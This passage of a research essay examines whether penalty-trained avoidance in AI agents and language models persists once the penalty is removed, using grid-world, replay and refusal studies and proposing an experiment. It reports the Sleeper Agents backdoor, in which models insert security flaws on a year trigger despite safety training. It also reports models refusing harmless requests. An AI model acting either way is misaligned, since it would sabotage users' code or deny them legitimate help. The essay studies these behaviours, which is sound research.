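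However, GRPO also reinforces some answers when it penalizes others because, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, the advantages in a group always add up to zero. In the password example, the two penalized answers have a combined advantage of about −3.46 and the other six share +3.46. If all six are refusals, the update trains the model to refuse as well as not to reveal the password. Refusing is then a definite response to the request, somewhat like a jump in response to a light. If the six answers have little in common, the update strengthens no single replacement.

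A developer can also train active avoidance directly, for example by penalizing a coding agent whenever it skips a security check before installing software. The agent then has to run the check to prevent the penalty, as a dog has to act in an avoidance experiment. The check takes time, so if the developer removed the penalty but still rewarded speed, agents that skipped the check would score higher.

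To test whether active avoidance lasts longer than passive avoidance in AI systems, researchers could penalize one agent for skipping a required check and another for using a forbidden shortcut. They would have to make both violations equally rare before removing the penalties, then give the same small reward for each violation. If the second agent returned to its old behavior sooner, the difference would be hard to attribute to a larger reward or more chances to discover it.

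## Evidence on whether penalty-trained behavior in AI systems persists

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trained a language model with a penalty, then continued training without it and checked whether the behavior lasted. One may exist under another name, since researchers who study forgetting, safety training and reinforcement learning use different terms for similar things. The closest direct test used much simpler agents that move around a grid.

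### Removing the penalty from grid-world agents

The test comes from a preprint, *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026), which used agents with an actor and a critic. In one grid, a valuable goal lay at the end of a corridor lined with lava, and a goal worth 15 percent as much lay equally far away in the open. Ordinary agents chose the valuable goal 73 percent of the time. Prasad penalized other agents for having danger in view, and those given the largest penalty never chose the valuable goal.

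Prasad then continued training the most heavily penalized agents, keeping the penalty for some and removing it for others. Those without the penalty chose the valuable goal 20 percent of the time, and those with it 0 percent. In a second grid, agents had learned to take a long detour because the short route contained a shock. Again, 20 percent used the short route after the shock was removed, and none did while it remained.

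Avoidance seems to have outlasted the penalty completely in four out of five agents, so this probably wasn't a slight recovery in all of them. Each average comes from only five agents and has a confidence interval of plus or minus 39 percentage points, which is what we would get if one agent took the feared route every time and the other four never did.

The lava result is less impressive when compared with agents that had the same kind of critic but no penalty, since they chose the valuable goal only 53 percent of the time. If each of these agents settles permanently on one goal, about 15 percent of groups of five would contain at most one agent that chose the lava corridor. Chance could therefore explain much of the difference between the formerly penalized agents and those that were never penalized.

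Prasad also tried a version of exposure therapy, penalizing the safe route and gradually reducing this new penalty to zero. Afterwards the agents took the feared route 93 percent of the time in the lava grid and 90 percent in the shock grid. Rewarding them for reaching the feared route had failed because they never went there to collect the reward. Prasad concludes that avoidance lasts because the agent never learns that the feared route has become harmless, which is close to Seligman and Johnston's explanation of avoidance in dogs.

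However, 93 percent is well above the rate for agents that had never been afraid of the corridor, so the treatment did more than undo the original avoidance. The agents may have learned to avoid the safe route and kept avoiding it after the penalty for taking it ended. The larger reward at the end of the corridor would also have kept them going there.

Penalties do not always have lasting effects. In another condition, Prasad penalized agents for having no danger in view, and they learned to stay close to lava. They died in 53 percent of episodes while the penalty remained and in none after Prasad removed it. An agent near lava often dies before it reaches the goal, so it does better as soon as it moves away, while an agent on the safe route reaches a goal every time and has much less reason to try anything else. Persistence here seems to depend more on what an agent loses by continuing the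 behavior than on whether a penalty or a reward started it.

Prasad measured which routes the agents took, so the results cannot show whether the critic still predicted harm in the corridor. The agents could have kept avoiding the corridor after that prediction had faded, as in the actor-critic example, or they could have avoided it because of an old prediction they never corrected.

### Agents that forget a danger

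Ten years earlier, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) reported nearly the opposite problem in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. They trained agents that used a neural network to estimate the value of each action. In a simple game, an agent on a hill earned more the higher it climbed, but fell off if it went too far. The agents soon learned to turn back before the edge. With more training, they went back to climbing regardless of where they were, and fell again.

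Lipton and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. The network learned from a store of past experiences. Once the agent had learned to turn back, it rarely fell, and the old falls dropped out of the store or became a tiny part of it. Climbing was the right choice almost everywhere else on the hill. Because the same weights produced the estimates for the whole hill, training on the rest of it also changed the estimates near the edge. The stored-value agent in the shuttle box could not have forgotten this way, because it had a separate number for each action.

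These agents stopped avoiding the fall although it was a real danger throughout, so this was not extinction. The result shows that a network can lose an avoidance response without any evidence that the danger has passed, whereas Solomon's dogs kept avoiding a shock that had been switched off.

Lipton and colleagues' solution was a second network, called a fear model, that predicted the chance of a catastrophe within the next few steps. The software kept the dangerous experiences permanently, trained the fear model on equal numbers of dangerous and safe moments, and subtracted its prediction from the value of approaching danger. In the hill game, every agent with a fear model eventually stopped falling. The benefit was less consistent in Atari games. In *Seaquest*, for example, agents with a fear model scored more points but lost lives about as often as agents without one.

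The agents kept avoiding the edge because the fear model kept penalizing them, so they do not show avoidance without fear. A more relevant experiment would turn off the fear model in an agent that had long avoided the edge, then continue training.

*Trial without Error* (2017) describes a similar problem in agents that played Pong. A human overseer first blocked every catastrophic move. After the blocking ended, the agents received a negative reward for such moves and made fewer of them, but never stopped completely. Agents that were still blocked attempted about one catastrophe per 100 episodes, and this rate fell only when the researchers froze the network's weights by setting the learning rate to zero.

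### When old training data keeps a rule alive

More recent experiments suggest that whether a trained behavior persists depends heavily on what happens to the old training data. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) trained small networks to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In 60 of the 144 situations, the first phase of training never rewarded breaking the rule. The networks met each situation about 139 times. The second phase always rewarded completing the task, even when this broke the rule.

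Brennan and colleagues trained some networks that learned to predict which action would earn a reward and others that learned by repeating the actions that had earned one. They trained both kinds with and without full replay, which mixes the network's whole history into later updates.

| What the network learned from | Full replay | Exposures to each situation in the second phase | How often it broke the rule |
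|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the rewarded action | No | 3.5 | Over 97% |
| Predicting the rewarded action | Yes | 21 | 12% |
| Repeating its rewarded actions | No | 10 | 100% |
| Repeating its rewarded actions | Yes | 21 | 0% |

With full replay, the software kept training the networks on the original rewards, so those rewards never really disappeared. The networks without replay are a better test of whether a disposition can last by itself, and they lost it almost at once. But this test was harsher than extinction because the second phase rewarded breaking the rule, as if Solomon had turned off the shock and started feeding the dogs for staying where they were.

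Brennan and colleagues also worked out how long a rule should last in an idealized learner that counts every experience equally. If it starts with no preference, the probability that it breaks the rule is

(1 + n) / (2 + N + n)

where N is the number of times it has met the situation in the first phase and n is the number of times in the second. After 100 lessons in following the rule, it takes 100 opposite lessons to bring the probability to one-half. After 1,000 lessons it takes 1,000. The first violation comes much sooner, typically after about 12 exposures in the first case and 37 in the second.

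Long training does not protect a rule from reversal if the learner forgets earlier experience. If each new experience moves its behavior a tenth of the way toward whatever was just rewarded, seven opposite lessons are enough to reverse the rule, however many earlier lessons supported it. Overtraining could therefore make a rule much more durable or make almost no difference, depending on how the system retains past experience.

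### Language models after further training

Experiments on language models raise the possibility that more training makes a behavior easier to lose. Developers use alignment training to make a model behave as they intend. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji and colleagues (2024) found that models tend to keep the patterns they learned in pretraining, when they learned to predict large amounts of text. When the researchers trained models in the opposite direction, the more deeply aligned models returned to their earlier behavior faster.

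Ji and colleagues attribute this to models seeing far more text in pretraining than in alignment. They compare alignment to stretching something elastic, in that the further a model is from its original behavior, the harder it is pulled back. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which extends the idea to individual training examples, reports that Ji and colleagues also found in their experiments that larger models lost their aligned behavior faster at first and more slowly later.

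In rats, by contrast, longer training made avoidance more likely to return after extinction. But a model that declines faster does not necessarily end up behaving worse. Suppose the same amount of reverse training takes a heavily trained model from 95 to 70 percent good answers and a lightly trained one from 75 to 65 percent. The heavily trained model has declined faster but still gives a higher share of good answers.

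Reverse training also opposes the behavior directly, so it cannot show what would happen if the developer merely stopped penalizing the alternative. A pull toward pretraining should not erode every prohibition. It could erode a prohibition on insulting people, because insults are common in the online text in a model's training data. It should not erode a prohibition on an invented word that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, because a return to pretraining would make the model use that word less.

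The best-known evidence that a trained behavior can survive later training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The models still inserted flaws after further training meant to make them safe. However, they had learned to do so from examples instead of penalties, and the safety training did not include the trigger, so it did not directly train against that behavior.

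### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced much of the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. That works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

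The reward for sounding nerdy favored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins, and there was no penalty for leaving them out. The reward applied only to answers given with the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that prompt.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward that favored goblins. GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality, mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 had. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and the example answers in its training data contained many goblins and gremlins. The increase therefore doesn't show that the habit outlasted its reward, since those examples also trained the model to mention goblins.

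Developers sometimes train a model on answers that an earlier model wrote. If the earlier model had learned to refuse certain requests because of a penalty, its refusals could be among those answers, and the new model might learn to refuse too, even though nobody had penalized it. The refusals would then have outlasted the penalty, but the new model would still have been trained to refuse.

### Refusals without a representation of harm

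All of these experiments change what a model receives in training. Another approach is to look inside a trained model and test whether it still refuses when its representation of harm is weak. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three models with 7 or 8 billion weights each. They recorded internal activity at the last word of a request and again just before the model began to answer.

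Activity at the end of the request mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, while activity just before the answer mostly reflected whether the model was about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues scored the model's representation of harmfulness by comparing the activity at the end of the request with its averages for harmful and harmless requests. A score above zero meant the activity was closer to the harmful average.

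The most relevant requests were harmless ones that the models had refused. The score classified 100 percent of these as harmless in Llama 2, 78.5 percent in Llama 3 and 91.6 percent in Qwen2. In most cases, the models refused even though their internal activity resembled their activity for safe requests.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity directly. They asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm, to which the correct answer was "No". Adding the difference between activity for harmful and harmless requests changed the answer to "Certainly". Adding the corresponding difference for refusal generally left it at "No". The first change seems to have altered the model's judgment of the request, while the second made it more likely to say no.

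Strengthening a model's representation of harm could also make it refuse harmless requests. Llama 3 refused as many as 94 percent of them, though the effect was much weaker in the other two models. Refusal did not always require this representation, just as practiced rats did not always need the frightening tone that made them cross more often.

Behavior can also disappear while the internal state linked to it remains. Refusals are fairly easy to remove from these models, and removing them leaves the representation of harm almost unchanged. Similarly, Mineka and Gino's rats stopped avoiding while the warning signal still suppressed their feeding.

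The mistaken refusals shouldn't be called avoidance without fear, because the requests were harmless all along and nobody had extinguished the representation of harm. A model may refuse because a request contains a word such as "kill", even if the user only wants to kill the lights in a room. The model would then be responding to a different cue, as a dog might jump at a light that resembled the original one. The models had also had several kinds of training, so there is no way to tell how much of their refusing came from penalties.

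A representation of fear would be a more literal counterpart to conditioned fear. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. A model can learn such concepts from text about people's emotions, so finding one does not show that a penalty produced it. To connect fear with penalized actions, researchers would have to show that the representation becomes active when the model could take such an action, and that changing the representation changes what the model does.

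### A test that could decide the matter

A decisive experiment should use a rule that a language model has no earlier reason to follow. Suppose a model can process files with either of two equally good tools. When a task carries a certain label, using tool A costs one point. The label is the warning signal, and choosing tool B is the avoidance response. The experiment would have four steps:

1. Train the model with the penalty until it uses tool A on fewer than 1 percent of labeled tasks, and save a copy. Give another copy ten times as much training. Train a third to choose tool B equally often by showing it examples, with no penalty.
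2. During training, look for a pattern of internal activity that predicts when tool A will lose a point, and track its strength.
3. Freeze each copy, remove that pattern and see which tool the model chooses. As a check, the model should no longer be able to say that tool A will score badly, but should still process files normally. Removing an unrelated pattern of the same size should have no effect.
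4. Restore the pattern, turn off the penalty and continue training. In some runs, let the model choose its tools as usual. In others, have the software pick tool A for half of the answers and train on that choice as if the model had made it. Keep the penalty on in a further set of runs.

If both tools score the same, every advantage is still zero, so some runs should give tool A a bonus of 0.01 points. The researchers would also have to stop GRPO from dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, to keep the bonus small. The push toward tool A would then be a hundredth as strong as the original push away from it when the model used both tools equally.

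Brennan and colleagues propose a related experiment in which later training rewards a language model for finishing a task whether or not it follows a rule. This would measure how well rule-following withstands a competing reward. The runs without that reward are needed to find out what happens when the penalty simply stops.

Each condition would need many more than Prasad's five runs, since a few agents that switch completely can produce a misleading average. The main results would then have fairly clear meanings:

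| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Removing the internal pattern ends avoidance in both penalized copies | Avoidance depends on that pattern, even after long training |
| Removing it ends avoidance only in the copy with less training | Long training makes avoidance independent of the pattern |
| Removing it ends avoidance in neither copy | The pattern was not needed, or something else can replace it |
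| With the bonus, avoidance lasts under ordinary sampling but fades when the software samples both tools | It lasted because the model rarely tried tool A |
| With the bonus and both tools sampled, avoidance lasts longer than in the copy trained on examples | The penalty produced an unusually durable disposition |
| Avoidance fades even while the penalty remains | The model is forgetting the rule |

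The second result would be the closest counterpart to Klein and colleagues' overtrained rats, whose avoidance no longer depended on the lateral amygdala. Finding out whether the behavior was also a habit would require a devaluation test, such as telling the model that points no longer count.

Comparing the two penalized copies would also test the predictions about overtraining. If the copy with ten times as much training takes much longer to return to tool A, the model is behaving like a learner that counts all its past experience. If both take about equally long, recent experience matters most. If the heavily trained copy returns first, the rebound that Ji and colleagues found under reverse training also occurs when a penalty is merely withdrawn.
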